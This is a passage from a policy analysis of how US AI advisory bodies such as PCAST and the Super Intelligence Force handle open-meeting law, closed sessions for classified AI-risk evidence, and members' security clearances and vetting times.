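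The lawsuit appears to have ended in a settlement in 2021, and the commission closed that October. No appeals court seems to have reviewed either ruling, and a decision by one district judge does not bind another. A panel whose statute used the same words would struggle to get around the reasoning, but Congress can avoid the argument by writing an exemption into the statute, as it did for the Solarium Commission.

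### The bodies that came afterwards

Congress was clearer about whether its next AI panel had to work in the open. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, it told the Commerce Secretary to charter a National AI Advisory Committee under FACA, exempting it only from the rule that committees expire after two years. The committee first met in May 2022 and held its meetings in public without anyone having to sue. The statute gave members no special means of obtaining classified evidence, and most of the committee's subjects, such as jobs, research and police use of AI, required little of it.

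In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which could advise it in private. President Biden had told the department to create the board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the Secretary exempt a committee from FACA by publishing a notice of the committee's purpose and members. The board included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. NSCAI had a similar kind of membership, but a court had ordered it to meet in public. The board published a framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. Two months later the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

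These two bodies appear below with the two that were active in late 2026, PCAST and the Super Intelligence Force. PCAST exists under Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

| Body | Legal basis | Duty to work in the open | Access to secrets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | Statute of 2020 | Full FACA duties, without the two-year expiry | No special provision in its statute | Still in law; unclear whether it meets |
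| AI Safety and Security Board | Executive order of 2023 and Homeland Security Act, section 871 | Public notice of purpose and members only | Depended on each member's clearance and need to know | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
| PCAST | Executive Order 14177 of 2025 | Full FACA duties | Possible for members who get clearances | Active; working on a study of AI risks |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement of October 2026, then a formal step | Probably none under FACA | Led by the Director of National Intelligence | Active |

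In this small group, the bodies that worked most closely with classified information had the weakest duties to work in the open. This may be partly deliberate, since a government that expects to discuss intelligence has a reason to choose a closed body. But a closed body also keeps its unclassified discussions private, while FACA would let an open body close just the sessions that involve classified material.

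### Do the outsiders have a vote or a veto?

Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and the other three officials named to it are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the under secretary of defense for research, and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the announcement did not indicate what authority the Force has and set no timetable. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Force had 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and make recommendations. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due at the beginning of February 2027.

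All four members hold full-time federal jobs, so the Force appears to fall under the exclusion that NSCAI failed to meet. But after the first meeting, on 15 October, the White House said the Force would engage with AI developers, consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and state law enforcement agencies, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump's announcement as also including religious organisations. Clayton has also spoken approvingly of how financial regulators developed risk models with banks. FACA could apply if some of these outside participants were so involved that they effectively became members.

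The leading case is *In re Cheney*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in 2005. President George W. Bush had asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a group of senior officials in drafting an energy policy. Two campaign groups, Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, claimed that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so regularly that they were really members. If they were, the group was not made up wholly of officials and should have opened its meetings and papers to the public.

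The court ruled against the campaigners. It held that a committee consists wholly of federal officials unless the President has given somebody else a vote in its decisions or, if it works by consensus, a veto over them. An outsider may attend, present evidence and persuade the members without becoming one. The judges compared such a person to a congressional aide, who may greatly influence a congressional committee but does not belong to it. In the health care case of 1993, the same court had suggested that a consultant who regularly attended and fully participated might count as a member, but little of that suggestion survived *Cheney*.

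The test is easiest to apply to David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs PCAST. If he brought a PCAST report to the Force, argued for it at length and persuaded all four officials, he still would not be a member under *Cheney*. If Trump then gave him a fifth seat with a vote, and he held only a temporary federal appointment like his previous one, the Force would no longer consist wholly of permanent officials and FACA would probably apply to it.

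A veto is harder to recognise. The Force wants to develop protocols for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. Unless a law required companies to follow such a protocol, a company could defeat it in practice by refusing to take part. That refusal would not be a veto in the sense of *Cheney*, because the Force could still recommend the protocol without the company's agreement. Each company would have a veto if Trump had told the Force to recommend only what every company at the meeting accepted.

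No published account of the Force mentions an outsider with a vote or a veto, so FACA probably does not cover it. This is an inference from news reports and White House statements, and no court has considered the question. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that, according to the White House, Trump had formally established the Force. A judge would start with whatever document Trump used to do so, and a provision on outside members could change that conclusion.

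The *Cheney* test is clear and leaves the President free to consult people. Under a looser test, a court would have to find out who said what in private meetings before it could decide whether the meetings should have been private. But the *Cheney* test does not account for influence, which is much of what Congress was worried about when it told committees to guard against special interests. A lobbyist could write every recommendation in a report and leave before the vote, and the public would have no right under FACA to know that he had been there.

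If the Force set up a standing council of company representatives to give it joint advice, that council would probably be an advisory committee under FACA, whatever the status of the Force itself. In his second ruling on NSCAI, the judge at the US District Court for the District of Columbia quoted a 1993 view that FACA seems to cover a formal group of private citizens whom the government brings together to give publicised advice as a group. Officials can avoid creating such a committee by meeting people one at a time or by asking each only for an individual opinion.

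The voluntary safety accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September raises a similar question. The companies promised to create an independent board to oversee their internal checks. They discussed the next steps with US officials around the beginning of December and want the board to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?", 2026). FACA covers groups that the government "utilizes" as well as those it sets up, but the Supreme Court read "utilizes" narrowly in 1989, in a case about the lawyers' association that vetted candidates for judgeships. Later courts have asked whether the government manages or controls the group. If the companies run the board themselves, it could judge whether they have kept their promises without meeting in public.

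FOIA might not apply to the Force either. McFadden refused to extend to NSCAI an exception for White House units that only advise and assist the President, but the Force may be such a unit. A request to the four officials' own agencies could turn up copies of some papers. But in a 2005 case about Cheney's energy group, an appeals court held that records Energy Department employees created or obtained while on loan to the group belonged to the group, not the department. The group was not an agency, so FOIA did not apply to the records.

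The public has so far depended on what the White House chooses to announce. The Force met again on 12 November and discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report cyberattacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* relied on a spokesperson's statement for its account of the meeting. An advisory committee under FACA would have had to announce the meeting beforehand and keep minutes, even if it had closed the session.

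### The PCAST study of AI risks

At its first meeting, the Force also decided to commission a report from PCAST on the risks of AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", which seems to refer to models that escape their developers' control. The report's scope is wider than that of the classified benchmarking Trump ordered in June, which covers only cyber operations.

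PCAST consists largely of outside experts, so it has the duties under FACA that the Force appears to lack. A memo on a laboratory's security breach can stay private while only the Force has it, but once officials give it to PCAST for the study, they need a FOIA exemption to keep it from the public. They could easily justify an exemption for a classified memo, but if the memo were unclassified and merely embarrassing, they would have to show that it was privileged or fell under some other exemption.

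In April 2024, President Biden's PCAST discussed a report on AI in scientific research in public for nearly an hour and then approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. Biden had requested the report in his executive order on AI. Members explained their recommendations, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had also served on NSCAI, discussed the possible downsides of both open-source and other models. By then, the text was ready for a vote. Smaller groups usually do most of the work on a PCAST report, and they can meet privately as long as the full council debates what they produce.

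A study of cyber and biological risks may need a lot of classified information, unlike a study of AI for science, which needs little. The council's members could write the risk study from published research, company reports and the tests that the Commerce Department's centre released before it stopped. That report would be easy to publish, but it might leave out the NSA's results, which could be the best evidence on cyber risks. If the members ask for those results, some of them will need clearances, and the council will have to close part of its discussions.

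PCAST moved a meeting to 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, whether the study was on the agenda, or which parts of the meeting were open. No text of the study seems to have appeared by early December.

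## How does a committee hear classified evidence and still keep a public docket?

If PCAST's members ask for the NSA's test results, officials will have to close the part of the meeting at which the NSA presents them. Only that part is closed to the public, and the committee's other duties under FACA still apply. A committee can therefore hear classified evidence and hold a public debate on the same day, if officials complete the paperwork for the closed session beforehand.

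### Closing a session, step by step

Most of that paperwork falls to the Designated Federal Officer, the government employee who calls and attends the committee's meetings. Under the current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the officer first asks the head of the agency to close all or part of a meeting. If the committee advises the President and no agency supports it, the request goes to the General Services Administration.

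The request must cite a specific ground for closing the meeting from the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. Congress passed that law to open the meetings of agencies run by boards or commissions, but listed ten grounds for closing them. FACA uses the same list.

The agency head, or an official acting for them, then decides whether to close the meeting, without a vote by the committee's members. Anyone may ask for a copy of the written reasons for closing. According to the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, an agency covered by the Sunshine Act needs a majority vote of its members to close a meeting. Its chief lawyer must publicly certify the ground for closing, and the agency must usually keep a full transcript or recording. FACA uses the Sunshine Act's list of grounds but does not include these safeguards.

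Next, the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register at least seven days before the meeting. The notice summarises the agenda, identifies any closed parts and cites the ground for closing them.

The seven-day minimum for public notice is shorter than the earlier one, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* gives as 15 days. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also generally allowed 30 days to review a request to close a meeting, and recommended that the agency's general counsel look at every request. The General Services Administration left both provisions out of the current text, which it issued in December 2025. It explained in the Federal Register's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) that it was removing material that no statute required.

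An agency head can shorten the notice period in exceptional circumstances. The Federal Register (2023) published notice of the Defense Science Board's 3 May 2023 meeting on the day it took place, with an explanation that the delay was beyond the officer's control. If the President waives notice for a committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the commission's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) also drop the requirement to give the public a copy of the decision to close the meeting. People might then learn of the meeting only from the committee's annual report, if at all.

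Only people the agency admits can attend a closed session. The Federal Register's *Missile Defense Advisory Committee; Notice of Closed Meeting* (2011) required a security clearance and a visit request from anyone seeking access. The Designated Federal Officer has to stay for the whole meeting, and so needs access to the same classified information as the members.

The chair has 90 days to certify the minutes, which must include copies of the reports the committee received. The agency releases whatever it can separate from the classified material, and it may not require people to file a FOIA request for it.

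A committee that has closed any part of a meeting must publish a report, at least once a year, summarising its activities and anything else that would inform the public. Neither FACA nor the rules set a minimum length or a list of contents, so a committee could probably comply with a few paragraphs.

### Which ground fits which evidence?

The Sunshine Act's first ground for closing a meeting covers information that an executive order allows officials to keep secret and that is "in fact properly classified". That ground fits the NSA's score for an unreleased model. A Secret stamp is not enough by itself under this wording, but an official deciding whether to close a meeting is unlikely to overrule the NSA about its own document.

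Restricted Data comes under the third ground, which applies when another statute requires secrecy. A panel would need this ground to hear what the Energy Department's experts found when they asked Claude about nuclear weapons.

The fourth ground covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a laboratory's account of how it trained or tested a model. The whole committee can hear this evidence, but a member who works for a rival laboratory is a bigger problem here than at the NSA's briefing, and a company might refuse to present in front of that person.

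The ninth ground also allows an agency to close a session if early disclosure would be likely to "significantly frustrate" a proposed action. Commerce officials could have used it before they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, since advance warning would have let people use the models heavily or save their output before losing access. An agency cannot use this ground once it has told the public what it proposes, or if the law requires it to do so before acting.

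None of the ten grounds deals well with a jailbreak that an independent researcher has found. If the developer presents the weakness in confidence, the fourth ground probably applies. If a university researcher who owes no duty of confidence presents it, and no official has classified it, the committee may have no lawful way to exclude the public. It would do better to ask how serious the weakness is and leave out the instructions for exploiting it. Controlled unclassified information raises a similar difficulty, because the marking alone is not a ground for closing a meeting.

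The list also has no equivalent of FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects officials' internal advice, so a committee cannot exclude the public just because its members would speak more frankly in private. Once they finish with the NSA's results, they have to let the public back in before discussing whether Congress would accept their recommendations.

### How much of the meeting to close

In December 2011, the White House announced that PCAST would meet in public from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on 6 January 2012 to hear about shale gas and the work of the State Department's science adviser, and to review the progress of its own studies. The council might also meet privately with President Obama for about an hour. Officials cited the first ground for closing that session, saying that the conversation was likely to disclose matters kept secret for defence or foreign policy reasons.

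This arrangement, with one closed hour and a day of open discussion, is roughly what Congress intended in FACA. But the officials did not say what the secret matters were, even in general terms. The White House had used almost the same words to announce another closed hour with the President at PCAST's March 2010 meeting. Some of these conversations may well have touched on secrets, but the repeated wording suggests that officials closed them out of routine.

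Defence boards close much more of their meetings. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board advises the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department closed all three days of the board's meeting planned for 14–16 July 2026, including the final vote. According to the Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the board had to assess whether a missile test site and an army garrison on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, should join the department's group of major test ranges. The department had also closed a three-day board meeting planned for May.

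Officials justified closing the July meeting by saying that the classified material was "so intertwined" with the rest that the board could not reasonably discuss them separately. The department used the same sentence in a notice in the Federal Register (2023), so it may be standard wording. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering made the decision. Under the Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), that official can also assign the board tasks and passes its advice to the Secretary.

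The department has a reasonable argument. A missile range's capabilities are probably classified, and members who had to avoid the subject could hardly discuss whether the range was worth including. Splitting a discussion into open and closed parts also makes members lose their thread, and they cannot compare a public fact with a secret one while the public is listening. But ranges also raise questions of cost and management, and it is hard to believe that 30 hours of meetings contained nothing the board could have discussed openly.

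The Food and Drug Administration's rule, *Determination to close portions of advisory committee meetings* in the Code of Federal Regulations, says that "no committee meeting may be entirely closed". Much of what its committees protect is companies' drug data, which is more like a laboratory's test report than information about a missile site. Other civilian bodies also divide their meetings into open and closed portions. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) announced a partly closed meeting of the committee that advises NIST, and the National Science Board (2026) put the open portions of its February meeting on YouTube. A panel on AI would have plenty of public evidence to discuss, so officials would find it harder to show that all of it was intertwined with classified material.

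### What the docket still shows

Even when the whole meeting is closed, the public should be able to find out what question the committee was considering. The notice of the July meeting named the test site, cited the law that required the assessment and gave the date of the vote, so someone who knew the site could have sent the board evidence before the vote.

Anyone may file a written statement with a committee, whether or not its next meeting is open. The defence board asked for statements at least three days before the meeting so that members could consider them there. At the PCAST meeting in 2012, people could also speak for two minutes each, up to half an hour in total. If too many registered, the council would choose speakers at random.

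Both bodies treated every statement from the public as a public document. This protects the docket from secret lobbying, but it also makes the comment process a bad way to report a dangerous weakness in a model, because PCAST, for example, could have posted the details on its website.

The docket for a partly closed meeting should therefore contain the notice, the agenda, the public comments, the unclassified papers that members received, and minutes showing who attended. The agency can remove a name from the minutes if a FOIA exemption protects it, as one might for an intelligence officer. The current rules also encourage, but do not require, agencies to post papers online by the time members receive them. Posting them that early gives readers a chance to use them before the committee votes.

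### Does the real debate move to the subcommittees?

Committees do much of their work outside formal meetings. Two or more members can meet privately to gather information, do research or analyse facts, as long as they do not deliberate. For example, a group of members could visit the NSA and ask about its tests. Discussing what the committee should recommend would count as deliberating, and members could easily start doing so without noticing while trying to make sense of a surprising result.

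A subcommittee can go further and draft recommendations in private if it reports only to a parent committee. The U.S. Code counts "any subcommittee or other subgroup" as an advisory committee only if it advises the President or an agency, which leaves room for the exemption that NSCAI's working groups could probably use. The parent committee must itself still deliberate on the subcommittee's advice.

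One objection to having a subcommittee read the evidence and write the draft is that its members have usually settled the difficult questions before the public hears any of them. PCAST, for example, had its text on AI in science ready for a vote before the open discussion in 2024. The rule against rubber-stamping is also hard to enforce, because nobody can be sure whether the parent committee will deliberate until the subcommittee has finished its private meetings.

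Defenders of the practice can argue that 40 people cannot draft a report together, and can point to the limits in the defence board's charter. Its subcommittees may not brief the department, even orally, and must send their recommendations to the full board for "thorough deliberation". If most of the board's members sit on one subcommittee, that subcommittee may have to follow the open-meeting rules. Its records are open to inspection, subject to FOIA. A subgroup can also choose to meet in public, as PCAST's working group on advanced manufacturing did in 2011, when the White House announced an open regional meeting for it.

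The full committee's deliberation is supposed to justify the subcommittee's private meetings. This is reasonable for ordinary evidence, because the full committee can read what the subcommittee read and reject its conclusions. The justification is much weaker for classified evidence. If only cleared members sit on the subcommittee, the others cannot check its work and may have to take their colleagues' word for it. The subcommittee can also meet privately without a request to close, written reasons or public notice. A closed session of the full committee would leave a better record, even if some members had to wait outside.

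### The National Academies' alternative

An agency could instead pay the National Academy of Sciences to study AI risk. Under section 1014 of title 5, which governs the Academy's committees, members hear most outside evidence in public but deliberate in private by default, which reverses FACA's usual approach.

The Academy must let the public see the written material outsiders give to the committee, again except for protected information. It keeps this material in what it calls a public access file. The file does not have to include the committee's own drafts, which FACA would generally make public. The summary the Academy publishes after each private meeting must name the members who attended, the topics they discussed and the material they received.

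The Academy also decides which sessions to close. Agencies may not control how it meets these requirements, but when it delivers a report, it must certify in writing that it has followed them. Under FACA, an official whose department the committee is criticising could close or adjourn a session. Officials cannot do this to an Academy committee, but the committee still needs the NSA's permission to see the NSA's results.

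An Academy committee is better protected from the agency it advises, but the public never sees its members disagree. The Academy is probably the better choice if the main worry is that officials will steer the panel, while FACA is better if people need to see how the panel reached its conclusions.

### A two-day meeting on AI cyber risk

Suppose a FACA committee of 12 outside experts, seven of them with security clearances, meets on 9 and 10 March 2027 to advise the Commerce Secretary on AI models that can break into computer networks. The laboratory from the earlier example has agreed to publish its result of 40 successes in 100 attempts, but not its methods. The officer asks to close four agenda items to the public, and the notice appears by 2 March.

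| Time | Item | Open or closed | What enters the docket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00–11:00 | Members' interests; published research on AI and hacking | Open | Agenda, declarations, slides and papers |
| 11:00–12:00 | Public comments | Open | Written statements and speakers' names |
| 13:00–13:30 | The laboratory's result | Open | The figure of 40 in 100 and a public summary |
| 13:30–15:00 | The laboratory's methods and safeguards | Closed, ground 4 | Heading, ground, attendance and a redacted report |
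| 15:00–16:00 | A university researcher on jailbreaks | Open, without working instructions | Everything she submits |
| Day 2, 9:00–11:00 | The NSA's score and threshold | Closed, ground 1; cleared members only | Heading, ground, attendance and any releasable minutes |
| 11:00–12:00 | Cleared members discuss the NSA's evidence | Closed, ground 1 | The same |
| 13:00–13:30 | A restriction that Commerce is considering | Closed, ground 9 | Heading, ground and attendance; more once Commerce acts |
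| 13:30–16:00 | Debate and vote on recommendations | Open | Draft text, minutes and the vote |

Seven of the 12 hours are open to the public. The public hears the published evidence before the committee goes into closed session, so people have some basis for judging whether the secret evidence changed anyone's mind. All 12 members can attend the laboratory's closed session, but five must leave before the NSA's.

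Each closed item has its own justification. The hour after the NSA's briefing is closed because members need to talk about the score itself. If they use that hour to rehearse the afternoon's vote, they have gone beyond the reason the officer cited for closing it. The Commerce item would have to be open if the department had already announced its plan.

The final debate is the hardest part to run. A cleared member cannot reveal what the NSA concluded, and even "I was less worried yesterday" might reveal something about it. She can argue from the laboratory's figure of 40 in 100, the research and the public comments. Officials can check the draft recommendations for secrets before the session, but they cannot check in advance what members will say aloud. The officer can adjourn the meeting if someone starts to disclose a secret, but the audience may already have heard it.

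The five uncleared members then vote on recommendations that may rest on evidence they have not seen. They could abstain, ask for an unclassified summary, or vote only on what the public evidence supports. FACA does not specify which. The chair has until 8 June to certify the minutes, which should at least show who was present for each part of the evidence.

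## Who can get a security clearance, and how long does it take?

The five uncleared members of that committee could not have applied for clearances on their own before they joined. Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, an agency has to sponsor each applicant, and may do so only if it can foresee that the person will need classified information (Federal Register, 1995). A seat on a panel that expects a classified briefing would normally meet this requirement.

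Suppose the Commerce Department invites a computer science professor to join a panel on AI and cyber risk. She grew up in India and became a US citizen eight years ago. Her parents still live in Bengaluru, a Canadian institute pays for part of her research, and she used marijuana as a graduate student in California. Investigators will have to look into most of this, but none of it rules her out.

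### Joining the government for a few days a month

The department would probably appoint her as a special government employee, someone who works for an agency, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. She would keep her university job.

She also comes under a lighter version of the ethics rules for federal employees. She must file a confidential report on her finances, and it is a crime for her to work on a particular government matter that would affect them. An exemption lets committee members discuss general policy that affects their outside employer along with the rest of its industry. The exemption does not cover stock, so an AI laboratory employee with a large shareholding might need a waiver.

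Appointment to an advisory committee does not include a security clearance. Some members represent an industry or interest group and are not federal employees, but an agency can still have them vetted. The national rules in *SEAD 4*, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, also cover outside experts and consultants.

### From the questionnaire to the decision

The professor first fills in Standard Form 86, which asks for ten years of addresses and jobs, the citizenship of her close relatives, and seven years of foreign travel and close foreign contacts. A simpler form is coming, but agencies collected only about 300 copies of it between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. The council also found that investigators sent back 2.9%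 of applications that quarter for faults such as missing fingerprints, and that each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, usually conducts the investigation. Investigators may check an applicant's finances, travel, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, and interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, as a former intelligence executive explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

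An official called an adjudicator then decides whether she is eligible. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency makes 85% of these decisions for the federal government. The adjudicator weighs everything known about the applicant, good and bad, under 13 guidelines. Any doubt must be resolved in favour of national security, which is the opposite of the rule for classifying documents.

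An applicant who is denied a clearance can normally get written reasons, reply to them and appeal within the government. A court is unlikely to overturn the denial, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally leave the merits of such decisions to the executive branch.

### The guidelines most likely to trouble an AI researcher

No official figures break down refusals by profession, so any list of the guidelines that matter most to AI researchers has to be inferred from how they live and work. An obvious candidate is Guideline B, which covers whether an applicant's family and other ties abroad make it more likely that a foreign government could pressure or exploit her. An adjudicator would probably worry less about retired parents in Bengaluru than about a brother in the Chinese civil service. A long-established life in the United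 States counts in the applicant's favour.

Her Canadian money comes under the same guideline, and any work she does for the institute comes under Guideline L, on outside activities. Guideline L also covers service with any organisation, even an American one, that analyses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Read literally, that includes many AI policy institutes. The usual remedy is to disclose the work and let security officials judge whether it conflicts with her duties, or to give it up. Hiding foreign funding is a much bigger problem, because it also gives the adjudicator a reason to doubt the applicant's honesty.

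Guideline H covers drugs and follows federal law, so marijuana can count against her even though California allows it. Past use doesn't necessarily disqualify her if she stopped years ago and admits it. But a 2008 statute forbids agencies from clearing anyone who is currently an unlawful user of a controlled substance.

### Citizens only, with a narrow exception

Only US citizens can get a clearance. The professor qualifies because she naturalised, and she could also hold a second nationality, since *SEAD 4* does not treat dual citizenship as disqualifying in itself. A colleague with a green card cannot be cleared, however long he has lived in the country.

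Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give "limited access" to a non-citizen with special expertise if the agency has compelling reasons connected with its mission. The access covers one specific programme or project and excludes anything the United States would not release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the last ten years of the person's life. The Defense Department's rules for contractors cap this access at Secret and exclude intelligence information. A British researcher might therefore see a Secret test result that the NSA was willing to share with Britain, but could not hear everything a cleared colleague hears.

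### After the clearance

The separate approval for SCI comes from the intelligence agency responsible for the material. The law firm Compass Rose Legal Group notes that the 13 guidelines apply here too, and the agency may add requirements such as a polygraph test. The Energy Department issues its own clearances for Restricted Data.

Vetting continues for as long as a committee member holds a clearance. Investigators used to re-examine clearance holders every few years, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) ended those reviews, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Computers now check official records for problems such as arrests. The member must also report certain foreign contacts and get approval for private trips abroad, which for an academic may include conferences.

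Contractors complained at a recent meeting with DCSA that an open alert from these checks can stop an already cleared employee from moving to a new programme, and that nobody can tell them when officials will resolve it. A panel that recruits cleared members to save time could face the same delays.

### What members sign, and for how long

The professor signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, before she reads anything classified. It binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorised official before disclosing it. The government can prosecute her for some disclosures and claim any money she earns from them.

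The SCI agreement also requires prepublication review, which means signers must submit later writing to the government before showing it to anyone without the right access. This applies to any writing, including fiction, that contains SCI, claims to contain it, or describes activities related to it. The agency has up to 30 working days to reply. Defense Department rules set a similar requirement for the department's current and former personnel, which also covers writing that draws on secrets outside SCI.

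Thirty working days is six weeks, which is long enough to miss a conference deadline. The professor also cannot show the draft to her co-authors or students while she waits, unless they have access too. The duty should not apply to most of her papers, since it does not cover research unrelated to what she learned on the panel. But if she writes a paper on jailbreaks after the NSA has briefed her on similar ones, she may find it hard to say which of her ideas came from the briefing. Even if she would have written the paper anyway, the safe course is to submit it for review.

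Courts have mostly sided with the government on prepublication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though it did not claim that the book contained classified information. Five former officials later challenged the review system as vague and slow, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021. The government reasonably argues that authors are poor judges of what their own books reveal. But a reviewer may work for the agency that the author is criticising, and an author with a deadline may cut a lawful passage to avoid a dispute.

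### How long vetting takes

The latest government-wide figures, from the Performance Accountability Council, cover January to March 2026 and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. From the request for information to the recorded decision, the process took an average of 85 days for the tier that includes Secret clearances and 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret. The council projected averages of 82 and 146 days for the following quarter, with the same exclusion.

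Contractors' employees wait much longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported that DCSA's 2026 times for them averaged 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret across all cases. The Top Secret average consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide, so the decision now takes longer than the investigation.

Part of the gap comes from leaving out the slowest cases. Another part comes from military recruits, who make up a large share of the government-wide cases, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026). Many recruits are young, with short histories to check. The professor would count as a federal employee, but her case may well take as long as a contractor's because she has parents in India and a foreign grant.

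None of these numbers is very reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found significant reliability problems in the official data, including time at the start of the process that nobody measured. The Performance Accountability Council's main report for April to June 2026 gives 67 days for the investigation stage of the fastest Top Secret cases, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60.

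### Could a panel of 12 be ready within 120 days?

Suppose the Super Intelligence Force wanted a panel of 12 outsiders to advise it within its 120 days, and four of them already had clearances. The table assumes that the other eight submit forms without errors on the first day.

| Clearance | Average used | Days needed | Against the 120-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Government-wide, fastest 90% | 82 | 38 days to spare |
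| Secret | Contractors, all cases | 197 | 77 days late |
| Top Secret | Government-wide, fastest 90% | 146 | 26 days late |
| Top Secret | Contractors, all cases | 243 | 123 days late |

The four cleared members could probably hear evidence at their own clearance level within the first few weeks. The Defense Department takes about two days to accept an existing clearance when someone moves within the department. The council has no comparable figure yet for moves between departments, and SCI approval would take extra time.

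All 12 members could hear Secret evidence in time only if none of the eight new applicants faced a long delay. If each has a one in ten chance of being in the slowest tenth, the chance that all eight avoid it is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The panel also has to write its report and have officials check it for classified information. If that takes 30 days, members must hear the evidence by day 90, which leaves only eight days for briefings even if clearances take the average 82 days.

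On either average, the eight new members would not be cleared in time to hear Top Secret evidence. To hear it by day 90 at the government-wide pace, they would have had to submit their forms 56 days before the 90 days began, which would be 9 August if the count started when Trump announced the Force on 4 October.

### Ways to save time

Executive Order 12968 allows temporary access while an investigation is under way, but only to the categories of information that the person's work requires. In January 2025, Trump authorised broader interim access, at the Top Secret and SCI levels, for new White House staff for up to six months. The same authorisation for eight panel members would cover the whole 120 days.

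Officials who grant interim access accept a risk that no one has yet assessed. One of Trump's aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, according to an MS Now report cited by Homeland Security News Wire, though she has since received a clearance. Officials might also refuse interim access to someone like the professor, whose foreign ties they have not yet investigated.

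A preliminary determination is quicker and lets a new recruit start work before the investigation ends. Between April and June 2026, it took an average of 11 days in the tier that includes Secret and 24 days in the tier that includes Top Secret. The council describes it as permission to begin work, which is not the same as permission to read classified information. The eight could study public evidence while they wait for clearance.

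Congress sometimes tells agencies to speed up clearances. The 2002 law that created the 9/11 Commission required them to help provide clearances "expeditiously", but only as far as existing procedures allowed, and it set no deadline. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered officials to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national security problems. Its public text does not promise them faster clearances, but if the reserve's members were already cleared, the next panel would avoid much of the delay.

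Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, also sets clearance policy for the whole government. He could ask DCSA to process the eight applicants first, though the agency answers to the Defense Department. The Force's work can also continue beyond 120 days if necessary, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. An extension to 180 days would exceed the government-wide average for Top Secret by 34 days, but would still be shorter than the contractors' average for either level.

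## How do clearance requirements change who serves?

A government that wants advice within 120 days will be tempted to choose people who already have clearances. Even without a deadline, a panel that needs classified evidence loses some candidates because they are not citizens, some because they won't accept lifelong official review of their writing, and some because they can't spare the time. Those who remain are more likely to have worked for the government or one of its contractors.

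### The citizenship rule

The newest count of leading AI researchers, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (23 September 2026), traced more than 10,000 people with papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. About 34% of them worked in the United States. Only 13% had taken their first degree there, and 89% of that group had stayed. Graduates who stayed therefore made up about 12% of the sample, so roughly two thirds of the researchers working in the United States had taken their first degrees abroad.

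The count doesn't record citizenship, and many of those people have probably naturalised. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working at American institutions in 2019, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*. Six years later 87 were still in the country, 40 of them as professors. The share who cannot get a clearance is therefore likely to be well below two thirds, though still large. The rule probably affects young people most, since international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees in the United States (Myers, 2026, *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*).

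Citizens with family abroad can be cleared, but some may not want to apply. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. Researchers who feel this way may be reluctant to give investigators a list of their relatives.

### Writing under review, and finding the time

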